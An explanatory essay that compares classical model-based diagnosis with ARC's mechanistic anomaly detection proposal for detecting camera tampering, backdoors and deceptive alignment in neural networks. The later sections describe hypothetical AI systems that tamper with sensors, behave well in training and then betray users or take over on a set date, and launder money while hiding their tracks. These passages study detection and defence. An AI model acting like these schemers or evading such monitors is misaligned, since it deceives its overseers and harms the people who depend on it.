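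This works whenever the observation is a special case of the prediction, so it explains very little. Once we know that something is a fluid, assuming etc is the same as assuming that it is lubricating oil. Kautz wanted to keep out this kind of assumption. "The control system is compensating" is a better assumption because it identifies a part of the system and what it is doing.

### Accepting a more general prediction

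Another option is to keep the explanation unchanged and relax the test. In 1998 Marie-Odile Cordier rejected the requirement that an explanation entail the observation. According to Theseider Dupré, she accepts an explanation if its prediction is more general than the observation. The plan to get food then explains the trip to the A&P, because it predicts a trip to "some supermarket", which is more general than "the A&P".

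Kautz had also noticed that the plan entails a weaker statement that follows from the observation. That condition alone would be too easy to meet. A plan to cash a check entails "this person goes to a bank or to the A&P", which also follows from a trip to the A&P, but cashing a check does not explain that trip. Cordier's condition rules out this case because it compares the observation with the full prediction, "goes to a bank", which is not more general than "goes to the A&P".

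Her condition still accepts predictions that are too general to be useful. The pump fault predicts that the shortfall will grow, stay the same or shrink. Because this is more general than "it shrinks", the fault would count as an explanation of the recovery, and of any other trend. Cordier reverses the inclusion test by requiring the observed values to lie inside the predicted ones. This differs from the consistency test only when the observation is vague, since a single exact value passes both tests if it is among those predicted and fails both if it is not.

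Cordier also defines a weaker notion, *conditional explanation*, which requires only that something be more specific than both the prediction and the observation. For example, A is more specific than both the prediction "A or B" and the observation "A or C". For predicted and observed values, this means that the two sets share a value, so, as Theseider Dupré points out, conditional explanation is the same as consistency-based explanation.

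Besnard, Cordier and Moinard (2008), in *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation*, derived explanations from causal statements and a hierarchy of categories. Such a hierarchy could exclude empty generalities, such as "some trend or other", provided no one includes them as categories.

### What an explanation leads us to expect

Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, require an explanation to make us expect the observation, but they allow exceptions. For example, the sprinkler being on explains why the grass is wet, even though a tarpaulin would have kept it dry. A full explanation might also include "there was no tarpaulin", "the water main was intact" and so on, but nobody can list all such conditions. An assumption literal would stand for the whole list, whereas Boutilier and Becher take circumstances to be normal until there is evidence that they are not.

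They do this by ranking possible states of the world by plausibility. A *predictively* explains B if B is true in all the most plausible states in which A is true. In the most plausible states with rain, nothing covers the grass, so rain explains why it is wet. In the most plausible states with both rain and a cover, the grass is dry, so "rain and a cover" does not explain wet grass. Predictive explanation is therefore nonmonotonic, unlike entailment.

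The definition needs another condition for things we already believe. If we already believe that the grass is wet, we will still believe it after accepting that the grass is green, so the color would count as an explanation. To rule this out, we imagine giving up the belief that the grass is wet and ask whether the proposed explanation would restore it, as rain would but greenness would not. Boutilier and Becher prove that this test is equivalent to asking whether we would also reject the explanation if the grass were not wet.

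They also define weaker forms of explanation. A *might explanation* only has to make the observation possible. Suppose Fred can shop at a nearby supermarket or at either of two that are farther away. We expect him to choose the nearby one, but he goes to one of the others. Disliking the service at the nearby supermarket would explain why he didn't go there, but not why he chose this distant supermarket over the other.

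The *weak explanation* falls between the two and allows for states that can't be ranked against each other. The example uses three defaults: students are adults, adults have jobs, and students don't have jobs. If someone is a student, we can't satisfy all three, and the ranking doesn't determine which to give up. In some of the most plausible states the student has a job, and in others she doesn't, so "She is a student" weakly explains either outcome. If we give the defaults about students priority over the one about adults, being a student predicts having no job.

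| Form | In the most plausible states where the explanation is true | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The observation is true in all of them | Diagnoses that entail the observation |
| Weak | The observation is true throughout at least one group of equally plausible states | Explanations in Poole's Theorist, with the defaults left unstated |
| Might | The observation is true in at least one of them | Consistency-based diagnoses |

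Poole's own explanations include the defaults they use and entail the observation. They look weaker here only because Boutilier and Becher omit the defaults, as Console and colleagues omitted the assumption literal when they reported "influenza".

To reconstruct consistency-based diagnosis, they treat one state as more plausible than another if its faulty components are a proper subset of the other's. The most plausible states in which a given component is faulty are therefore those in which the rest are normal. In their example, a lamp may be bright, dim or dark, and the model states only that it is bright if the plug and the bulb are normal. If the lamp is dim, a faulty plug, a faulty bulb, and both faults together are each might explanations. If we add rules that exactly one fault makes the lamp dim and two make it dark, the model becomes fully predictive, so every might explanation is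 also a predictive one.

Suppose we know only that any fault leaves the lamp dim or dark. No diagnosis then predicts "dim". Boutilier and Becher suggest merging "dim" and "dark" into "not bright", which all three diagnoses predict. This seems to me better than Cordier's more general predictions, though it has much the same effect, because it makes clear that we have explained why the lamp is not bright but not why it is dim rather than dark.

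Their account can also combine the standards, as Console and Torasso did, but it can't provide an expectation that the model-builder doesn't have. If control systems normally overcome pump faults, a pump fault predictively explains the tank's recovery, and we needn't mention compensation. Without that default, the fault is only a might explanation.

Some good explanations don't even make the observation plausible. Boutilier and Becher give the example of unsafe sex as an explanation of why someone developed AIDS. Unsafe sex makes the illness more likely, but we may still expect the person not to develop it. The explanation then fails even the might test. They suggest comparing how plausible the observation is with and without the explanation, which Peter Gärdenfors had already done with probabilities.

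### Finding the part or describing the fault

Whether a weaker explanation is good enough depends on what we want to use it for. *A Formal Analysis of Diagnosis and Diagnostic Reasoning* (Weber and Provijn, 1999) distinguishes *explanatory* diagnoses, which entail the observations, from *non-explanatory* diagnoses, which only restore consistency.

Weber and Provijn's example is a circuit with an AND gate and two exclusive-or gates. One of the exclusive-or gates, b, feeds the other two gates. It receives a 1 and a 0, so it should output 1. Both outputs of the circuit are wrong, as they would be if b output 0 instead. The non-explanatory diagnosis is that b is not an exclusive-or gate. Assuming that the other two gates are both faulty would also restore consistency, but Weber and Provijn keep only the diagnoses with the fewest faulty components.

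An explanatory diagnosis also specifies what kind of gate b has become. A gate with two inputs has four possible input pairs and gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 kinds. Eight output 0 when they receive a 1 and a 0, and each of these entails the observations. Weber and Provijn call these *weak* explanatory diagnoses. A diagnosis is *strong* if only one description of b remains. In their follow-up test, b receives two 1s and the circuit's outputs stay the same, which rules out four of the eight kinds. Testing the two remaining input pairs would leave one kind, as long as b behaves consistently and the other gates work.

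An engineer can replace b with only the non-explanatory diagnosis. An explanatory diagnosis would let the engineer leave b in place and compensate for it elsewhere. For example, if b output 1 exactly when its inputs matched, an inverter after it would restore the original function. But if several descriptions of b remain possible, the same modification might work under one and fail under another.

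Weber and Provijn find only explanatory diagnoses in medicine, where programs usually don't divide the patient into components. They allow a diagnosis to explain only some of the findings, and to make those probable rather than certain. Their example is INTERNIST-I, a program that covered about 500 diseases. It gives a disease points for findings that suggest it, and subtracts points for expected findings that the patient lacks and for findings the disease leaves unexplained. The size of the last penalty depends on the finding's "import", a rating from 1 to 5 of how much it needs an explanation. The program proposes a disease once it leads by 90 points, and then looks for a second disease only if an unexplained finding has an import above 2. For Console and Torasso, a diagnosis either must cover an observation or need not, whereas INTERNIST-I makes this a matter of degree.

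### Two causes that each imply the effect

All eight descriptions of b entail the observations, and at most one of them is true, so further tests can rule out the false ones. But even a true diagnosis that entails the observation may not be the reason for it.

This can happen when the rule runs from effect to cause, as with the knocking engine and its bad timing. Boutilier and Becher admit that their definition also lets wet grass explain rain. They suggest that intervening could show the direction of causation, since wetting the grass ourselves doesn't make it rain.

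Even with rules that run from cause to effect, we may pick the wrong cause. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain a fact when we derive it from particular facts and general laws. In a standard objection, a man eats a pound of arsenic, and anyone who does this dies within 24 hours. An hour after he eats it, before the poison has taken effect, a bus runs him over and kills him. The law and the fact that he ate the arsenic are both true, and together they entail that he dies within 24 hours, but the arsenic didn't kill him. Philosophers call this *causal preemption*, in which one sufficient cause acts before another can.

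The collision was also enough to kill him, so the arsenic and the collision each entail the death. A rule of parsimony would reject only the combination of the two. Each explanation is consistent with everything we have observed. Each also passes Boutilier and Becher's test, because if the man were alive we would conclude that he had neither eaten the arsenic nor been hit by the bus. Asking whether he would have lived without the collision doesn't help either, since the arsenic would have killed him.

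Machines can have the same problem. Suppose a water pipe has a hole and, upstream of it, a complete blockage. Either fault alone would reduce the flow at the outlet, but no water reaches the hole, so the hole isn't reducing the flow now. This hardly matters for a repair, because the technician has to fix both faults, but it matters a great deal if we want to know what produced a particular result, such as whether a camera image of a diamond comes from the diamond or from a fake. The next section discusses that example.

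Adding detail to the model and the observations can separate the two causes. If the observation is that the man died of crushing injuries, only the collision can entail it. If the model describes how arsenic kills, an autopsy can show that the poison had not yet caused fatal damage. The model then needs a more careful rule, that arsenic kills within a day unless something else kills first. Under this rule, the arsenic alone no longer entails the death.

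The remedies for Kautz's problem often remove detail from the observation. Replacing "the A&P" with "some supermarket", or "dim" with "not bright", makes the observation easier to entail, but the omitted detail may be what we need to tell which cause acted.

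## Testing whether a network's usual explanation applies to a new input

Several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a neural network predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Suppose it predicts that the diamond will stay in view. The diamond may really stay in the vault, or a thief may be about to replace it with a fake or feed the cameras a false picture. The predicted images would look the same in all three cases.

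In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed telling them apart by how the network arrives at its prediction. He describes the idea, developed with Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a network has computed but doesn't show in its output. A network that correctly predicts how a fake will look on camera has presumably represented the fake somewhere in its calculation. If so, the calculation should differ from the usual one, and we might detect the difference without knowing how the network represents fakes.

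### The diamond and the fake

The method starts from trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The network's predictions in these cases are very specific. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next.

One explanation for the pattern is that training made the network match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside. The weights alone determine what a trained network does with an input, so the pattern should also have a mechanistic explanation, which will differ between networks. One network might treat objects as basic units that persist by assumption. Another might simulate physics in detail, and the image would stay the same because simulated light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement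 of atoms.

For the network that simulates physics, suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made the fake reflect light in nearly the same way. The usual explanation doesn't apply, because it relies on the arrangement of atoms staying stable, and the swap changed that arrangement. The explanation also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, because they no longer record light from those atoms.

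Even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond would not restore the usual explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. Here, someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave their arrangement unchanged. Christiano suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and keep it appearing on camera for the normal reason. If a robber's action did keep it appearing for that reason, he thinks we could plausibly define the action as "not stealing the diamond".

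Christiano also suggests some much simpler tests. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that become live or dead by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically, so a glider passes the second sensor 200 steps after the first. In all the trusted cases with this delay, a single glider has passed both sensors. On a new input, two separate gliders might hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. The readings would be identical, but a successful method would detect that nothing had traveled from one sensor to the other.

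### Dividing a deviation among its causes

To state the problem generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the network's output on input x. For the vault, f(x) could be 1 if the network predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be the trusted data, E[f] the average of f on D, and x\* the new input. The question is how much of the deviation

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the normal reasons, meaning the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones. If the diamond appears safe in half of the trusted cases, E[f] is 0.5, and every new input on which it appears safe deviates by 0.5. The deviation is the same for a real diamond and a fake, so its size tells us nothing until we can divide it among its causes.

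A mechanistic test differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which Xu illustrated with a widget factory in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. The factory might reject any widget that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. A mechanistic test instead compares the network's calculations. If a network has learned to add two numbers and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data, Xu would not count this as an anomaly as long as the network adds them in the same way. But an ordinary-looking input may set off an unusual calculation. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) notes that, unlike interpretability research, the approach doesn't need to make a network's workings understandable to people.

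### Scoring a new input

It would be simplest to explain the behavior on D and check whether the same explanation covers x\*. But a complete explanation may include bad mechanisms as well as good ones. Even if no trusted case involves tampering, tampering may have had a small probability of occurring there, and the best explanation of why diamonds appear safe would then include it. We can't remove the bad mechanisms, because we don't know which ones they are. If we have prepared D carefully, however, we may be confident that they account for very little of the behavior. ARC's algorithm relies on this:

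1. Find an explanation of the behavior on D, in this case that the diamond often appears safe.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the share of that behavior due to bad reasons.
3. Call a sub-explanation, a selection of the mechanisms in the explanation with the rest left out, *plausibly good* if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D.
4. Score x\* by the least that any plausibly good sub-explanation explains of the behavior on x\*.

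A low score means that the diamond may appear safe for an abnormal reason. The algorithm takes the lowest score among the plausibly good sub-explanations because one of them contains all the good mechanisms and none of the bad ones. We can't identify this sub-explanation, but we know it is plausibly good because the bad mechanisms account for less than ε. If the diamond appears safe on x\* only because of tampering, this sub-explanation explains none of that appearance, so the score is zero.

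Suppose the diamond always appears safe for exactly one of four reasons. In 0.60 of cases nobody enters the vault, and in 0.3994 staff enter but leave the diamond alone. In 0.0005 an earth tremor shakes the vault without moving the diamond, which is harmless but rare. In 0.0001 someone tampers with the cameras. With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation is plausibly good if the shares of the reasons it includes add up to at least 0.999.

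| Reasons left out | Share explained | Plausibly good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| Tampering | 0.9999 | Yes |
| Tremor | 0.9995 | Yes |
| Tremor and tampering | 0.9994 | Yes |
| Staff visit | 0.6006 | No |
| Nobody enters | 0.4 | No |

Every plausibly good sub-explanation includes "nobody enters" and "staff visit", so a new input on which the diamond appears safe for either reason gets the full score of 1 and passes. If the reason is a tremor, we can choose a plausibly good sub-explanation that leaves out tremors and so explains nothing about this input. The score is then 0, and the algorithm flags the input, as it does when the reason is tampering.

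When the reasons are separate, as here, the algorithm flags any reason whose share of the behavior is no more than ε. In this example, it flags six of every 10,000 cases, and five of those are false alarms. An ε of 0.0003 would let tremors pass and still catch tampering, but to choose it we would need to know how common each reason is, and we have only an upper limit for the bad ones. If we set ε below 0.0001, tampering would pass. If tremors were rarer than tampering, no value of ε would catch tampering without also flagging tremors.

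False alarms can also be much more frequent. Christiano imagines that ε is one in a billion and that the behavior depends on a billion equally important mechanisms, each a different type of object permanence. We can leave any one of them out of the explanation, so an input that depends on a single type looks just as suspicious as tampering. He thinks we could manage this by either making ε smaller or having the AI propose plans that rely on the mechanisms in roughly their normal proportions.

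The algorithm also needs a limit on what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano says choosing one should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can cherry-pick cases. If a sub-explanation could make exceptions for individual inputs, one would be "all the usual mechanisms, except on x\*". It would explain nearly everything on D and nothing on x\*, so the algorithm would flag every input.

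### Estimates that a new fact can overturn

The example gave the four shares, but a real network doesn't come with a list of reasons and their shares. We need to define an explanation and find a way to measure how much it explains. ARC doesn't expect to prove from the weights of a complex predictor that diamonds persist, so it looks for something weaker than proof that still derives the behavior from the weights.

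Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this a *heuristic argument*. Their first example estimates the number of twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, up to some large number N. A random number in this range is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. If we also treat the pairs as independent of each other, we conclude that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many.

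The heuristic argument that there are infinitely many twin primes gives the same estimate and the same certainty when applied to x and x + 1, but there its conclusion is false. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes. For twin primes, all the corrections known so far raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out a discovery that changes it completely. The argument's probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. Heuristic arguments are therefore nonmonotonic, since new information can overturn their conclusions, just as a further reading can rule out a diagnosis.

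Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a quantity and any number of heuristic arguments and always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. A program that checks proofs, by contrast, returns no result until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

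Work on heuristic estimators doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Xu gave Filan an example of how true statements can mislead. Suppose a quantity is a weighted sum of many terms, each +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, so the initial estimate is 0. If someone reveals only the +1 terms, each true statement raises the estimate. Xu proposes giving the estimator everything the person looked at, including the terms they left out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a related requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

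The same reasoning applies to a network's activations. Suppose the network multiplies two activations, X and Y. The default estimate of the average product is the product of the averages, and a heuristic argument can correct it by pointing out that X and Y are correlated:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how much X and Y vary together. If X is +1 or −1 with equal probability and Y always equals X, both averages are 0, so the default estimate of the average of XY is 0. But XY is always 1. Adding the covariance, which is also 1, corrects the estimate. *Cumulant propagation* extends this to a whole network by carrying averages, variances, covariances and more complex statistics from one layer to the next.

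In the algorithm, an explanation is roughly a list of the correlations we must track to predict the behavior, and a sub-explanation tracks only some of them. Xu measures how much a heuristic argument explains by the share of the variance in the network's behavior that it accounts for. In his version of the test, we look for an argument that explains 99.9% of the variance on the training data but does not explain the new input. If one exists, the new input depends on a part of the network that accounted for at most 0.1% of that variance.

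Xu also warned that a real network's mechanisms will probably form "an entire layered mess", in which they constantly interact. If so, we can't assign each mechanism a share and add up the shares, as we did for the four reasons. Christiano was optimistic that the same idea would work for more general explanations, but this is still unproven.

### A defense that nobody has seen before

The tremor was rare, but it did occur in the trusted data. An AI protecting the diamond may have to do something entirely new. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and then a robber appears and the AI stops the robber with a clever defense. The diamond appears safe because of that defense, which plays no part in explaining why the diamond appears safe on D, so the algorithm flags the new case just as it would flag tampering.

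Christiano considers this a more severe problem than the rare false alarms. He thinks the method would still be useful, since an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could do better than people at many tasks, and in some applications it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations for closer oversight. But he gives most weight to the possibility of a better test.

Xu told Filan that the better test should allow the diamond to be in the vault for any reason but require it to appear on camera for the normal reason. A single sensor can't separate the reason the diamond is there from the reason it appears on camera, because everything that leads to the sensor's reading, including the defense, lies on one causal path. The proposal therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and each sensor indicates a diamond in half of all the trusted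 cases. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate a diamond in a quarter of the cases, but both do so in half because the same diamond causes both readings.

The new test still looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the two sensors' agreement on x\*, but now under two conditions. The sub-explanation must explain at least 1 − ε of their agreement on D and also explain each sensor's reading on x\* separately.

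If the AI has honestly defended the diamond, the sub-explanation must include the defense, because otherwise it couldn't explain why either sensor indicates a diamond. It must also include the link from the diamond's presence to the agreement between the sensors, because this link explains nearly all the agreement on D. Together, the defense and this link explain why both sensors indicate a diamond on x\*, so the input passes.

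If someone has tampered with both sensors, the sub-explanation must include the tampering's effects on the camera and on the pressure plate. But it may leave out the effect on whether they agree, since this hardly ever mattered on D. It then explains each reading but not why both occur together, so the test flags the input.

In Xu's example, a predictor takes five levers as input. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth the other. Each lever costs $1 to flip, so a search for the cheapest plan that activates both sensors would choose the last two, for $2. The new test should reject that plan and accept the wall, even if no trusted case had a wall.

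In the tampering case, the sub-explanation includes "the camera shows a diamond" and "the plate registers a diamond" but not "both do". Xu admits that this sounds absurd. No probability distribution allows it, which is one reason ARC doesn't require a heuristic estimator to represent one. Whether the proposal works depends on the details of how explanations work, so in 2022 ARC had mostly put it aside until it knew more. Christiano found the proposal plausible for simple explanations such as those from cumulant propagation.

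### The nanobot case

David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, pressed the objection about novel defenses in a series of posts that year. In his example, the trusted data contains no nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include this rescue in the usual explanation and still exclude tampering.

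According to Matolcsi, his former colleagues agreed that a test based only on a set of examples would flag cases like this, but they expected only outlandish events to cause such false alarms. He thought a slightly unfamiliar drilling machine might be enough. He also doubted whether this was a real disagreement, since nobody had a working algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

In principle, the two-sensor test handles the nanobots correctly. They are a new reason for the diamond to be in the vault, but once it is there, the sensors agree for the usual reason. This requires the explanation to include an intermediate step, something like "the diamond is in the vault", that separates how the diamond got there from how the sensors respond to it. A network may not organize its calculation this way.

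Matolcsi describes a later version of the proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If we delete half of the AI's actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defense may let the robber get the diamond, but the cameras still agree. One could therefore look for contradictory camera readings in the network's predictions for partial plans.

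Matolcsi has several objections to this too. Suppose the robber also tries to tamper with the cameras, and the AI defends every camera as well as the diamond. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber succeeds with some cameras and not others, so an honest plan produces contradictory readings. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. The test can also miss real tampering. If the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, deleting part of the plan may only prevent the hiring, and the cameras will still agree.

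### A schemer's usual reason

Christiano hoped that the method would also detect *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. He imagines a network trained to predict videos that selects whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training it predicts accurately, because this keeps it in use. After deployment, it gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Its answers in training vary because the events in the videos vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed, but in the rebellion they vary with its strategy. ARC hopes that an anomaly detector could pick up this change of mechanism.

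Matolcsi replies that a network like this, often called a schemer, may betray its users for its usual reason. In training and afterwards, it does whatever best helps it gain long-term power. If we define the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, we may also exclude many harmless responses to new situations, but with a broader definition the betrayal may pass the test. The network may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal wouldn't be entirely new.

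Filan had raised a similar problem with Xu in 2023. Suppose a network plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and each day it checks the date and acts on the plan. The calculation on day 50 looks like it does on any other day. Xu answered that an explanation of the good behavior in training has to include that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies.

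The same reply partly answers Matolcsi. "It does whatever gains power" doesn't explain why the network behaved well on the trusted data unless we add that behaving well was the best way to gain power in those cases. That added claim is false when the network betrays us. But Xu also wanted to let a network add larger numbers than before, because it still uses the same method. A schemer that works out its best move each time could also be using the same method on new inputs. To treat the two differently, we need a rule for how much detail an explanation must include, and neither Xu nor Christiano had one.

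More detail also means more false alarms. Xu notes that if we flag everything that was constant in training and has now changed, a network trained before 2024 might trigger an alarm the first time its input includes a date in 2024. This is less of a problem if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. A mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted cases should then be responsible for only about one case in a million, so we can flag every new mechanism, inspect it and add it to the list if it is harmless. But this reasoning doesn't help when conditions change, as they do for an AI that has to stop a new kind of robber.

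### From detecting anomalies to estimating averages

In 2022 ARC devoted about a third of its research to formalizing heuristic arguments and another third to using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was finding explanations of real networks at all, which Christiano thought might be impossible. In 2023 Xu estimated a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out as planned within about five years.

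Most of the work has since moved to a narrower problem. *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of this line of research, describes the current goal as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results, whereas ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses cumulant propagation to do this for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of layered network) with random weights. ARC has also started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

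Random weights contain no learned structure, but the diamond test depends on explaining what a network has learned. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by an ARC researcher, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC's main plan is now to estimate from the weights how often a network would cause a catastrophe, and then train the network until the estimate is low enough.

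The same post lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner". Its author thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how it would work, although many of his colleagues still think it's possible.

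Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations and use them for estimates, so the figure isn't comparable with Xu's. Christiano still believes that explanations would let us train a network according to the causes of what we observe, such as the real diamond that causes an image of a diamond. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

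## Which notion of diagnosis the test matches

ARC's researchers ask whether a network's usual explanation applies to a new input. "Applies" could mean that the explanation doesn't contradict what the network did, or that what the network did follows from the explanation. Nobody seems to have published work comparing ARC's test with the two notions of diagnosis, so the comparison here is an argument from their definitions.

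The closest published work uses consistency to find faults in learned systems. Bertossi's *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) represents a classifier as a small circuit that takes three features and outputs a label. When the label is wrong, it looks for the gates that may be faulty. Bertossi relates these diagnoses to actual causes, the events that brought about a particular outcome. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) works with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph. It treats the influences between nodes as components, each normal or faulty, and uses a solver to find the minimal sets of faulty influences.

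All of this work starts from behavior that looks wrong, but ARC's test is for behavior that looks right. When a system's outputs match its model's predictions, someone who sees only the outputs has no contradiction to start from, and the diagnosis under Reiter's definition is that nothing is wrong.

### A network with two ways to output 1

In one of ARC's suggested test problems, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. In the trusted cases it answers "yes" because it represents the first proposition as true, but on the new input it does so because it represents the second as true.

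The smallest network with this structure has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its output y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. On trusted data b is always 0, so the usual explanation of y = 1 is the rule

a = 1 → y = 1.

The table applies both standards to the three inputs for which y is 1. In the last column, the explanation also contains the closure "y is 1 only if a is 1".

| Input | Consistency | Covering | Consistency with the closure |
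|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| a = 0, b = 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| a = 1, b = 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The anomalous input is a = 0, b = 1, for which the observed output is y = 1. The rule implies nothing about y when a is 0, so this output neither contradicts the rule nor follows from it. It contradicts the closure, which implies that y is 0 when a is 0.

An explanation may include the closure without anyone intending it. The rule accounts for the trusted cases in which y is 1, but not for those in which y is 0. To account for both, the explanation must imply that y is 0 whenever a is 0, which is the closure in another form. The explanation then amounts to "y always equals a", which predicts exactly one output for every input, so the two standards must agree by Theseider Dupré's result on fully predictive models. They can disagree only about explanations that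 leave some outputs undetermined.

When a and b are both 1, every test passes, although b also contributed to y. This seems harmless in this network, since y would have been 1 without b. In a second network, b = 1 switches off the path from a. An intermediate activation h is 1 only if a is 1 and b is 0, and y is 1 if h or b is 1. This network gives the same output as the first for all four inputs, but when a and b are both 1, h is 0 and a contributes nothing, so this is a case of preemption.

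Detecting it requires an explanation that includes the intermediate step, in which a makes h 1 and h makes y 1. Reading h then shows that the first of these rules has failed, so even the consistency standard flags the input. Checking consistency with the activations can therefore detect that a usual mechanism has broken down, but it needs a closure to detect a new mechanism that bypasses the usual one, as b does when a is 0.

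*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has terms for the difference between the two networks. An explanation is *behaviorally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its steps match the network's internal mechanisms. "y is 1 if a or b is 1" is behaviorally faithful to both networks. Once we add the switch that turns off a's path, the explanation matches only the second network's mechanism.

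### Four tests on three cases

We can split the usual explanation of why the diamond appears on camera into two rules:

nobody tries to steal the diamond → the diamond stays in the vault

the diamond stays in the vault → the cameras show it

ARC draws a similar diagram in which an event happens if at least one of its causes does, so each event works like the toy network. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the cameras show a diamond even though both conditions are false. If the AI stops the thief with a new kind of defense, the diamond stays in the vault despite the attempted theft.

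The third case is a *backdoor*, a hidden response that someone has trained into a network. In ARC's version, the network learns an ordinary task and also learns to output large numbers on a special set of inputs. Suppose a network for screening loans approves applicants with high incomes, but also approves anyone whose application contains a certain phrase. An applicant with a low income uses the phrase. The usual explanation is "high income → approval", so a is a high income and b is the phrase.

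Two of the tests below use only the output. The other two also use activations, and we assume we can identify which ones represent income, attempted theft and the presence of the diamond.

| Test | Fake diamond | Backdoor | New honest defense | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the output | Pass | Pass | Pass | Whether the explanation allows this output at all |
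| Consistency with the output and activations | Pass, but flag if there is a closure for what the cameras show | Pass, but flag if there is a closure for approval | Pass, but flag if there is a closure for why the diamond stays | Which effects have a closure |
| Covering, with premises assumed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Whether any permitted premises would imply the output |
| Covering, with premises checked against activations | Flag | Flag | Flag, but pass if the derivation may start from "the diamond stays" | Where the derivation may start |

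The two tests that check only the output pass everything, and no better test of this kind could detect the fake. A test that compares only the explanation and the images has to pass the real diamond, and it must then pass the fake too, because the predicted images are the same for both.

Covering doesn't help here because abduction lets us assume "nobody tries to steal the diamond", from which the image follows. In ordinary diagnosis we want this freedom, since the assumption is the hypothesis we are looking for. In ARC's test, the same statement is about something the network has already computed, and we want to know whether it is true there. Covering revealed the anomaly in the toy network only because we could see that a was 0. If a were hidden, we could assume it was 1, and the rule would cover the output.

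Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a related reason for looking inside the network. He imagines an AI financial assistant that earns its reward on trusted data through good trades, but on a new input earns it by laundering money and covering its tracks. A sufficiently advanced reward system would already take the assistant's inputs and outputs into account, so anything it misses may be visible only in the assistant's internals.

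Adding activations to the consistency test is not enough. The activations show that someone tried to steal the diamond and that it is gone, but neither rule implies anything about the images in that situation. Adding a closure for the camera, "the cameras show a diamond only if it stayed in the vault", exposes the fake and still lets the honest defense pass. But if we also add "the diamond stays only if nobody tries to steal it", the test flags the defense too, so we can't add every closure that holds on the trusted data.

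Covering with checked premises flags the fake and the backdoor without a closure. Whether the honest defense passes depends on where we start the derivation. It passes if we can start from the presence of the diamond, because the second rule then covers the images, but it fails if we have to start from the absence of thieves.

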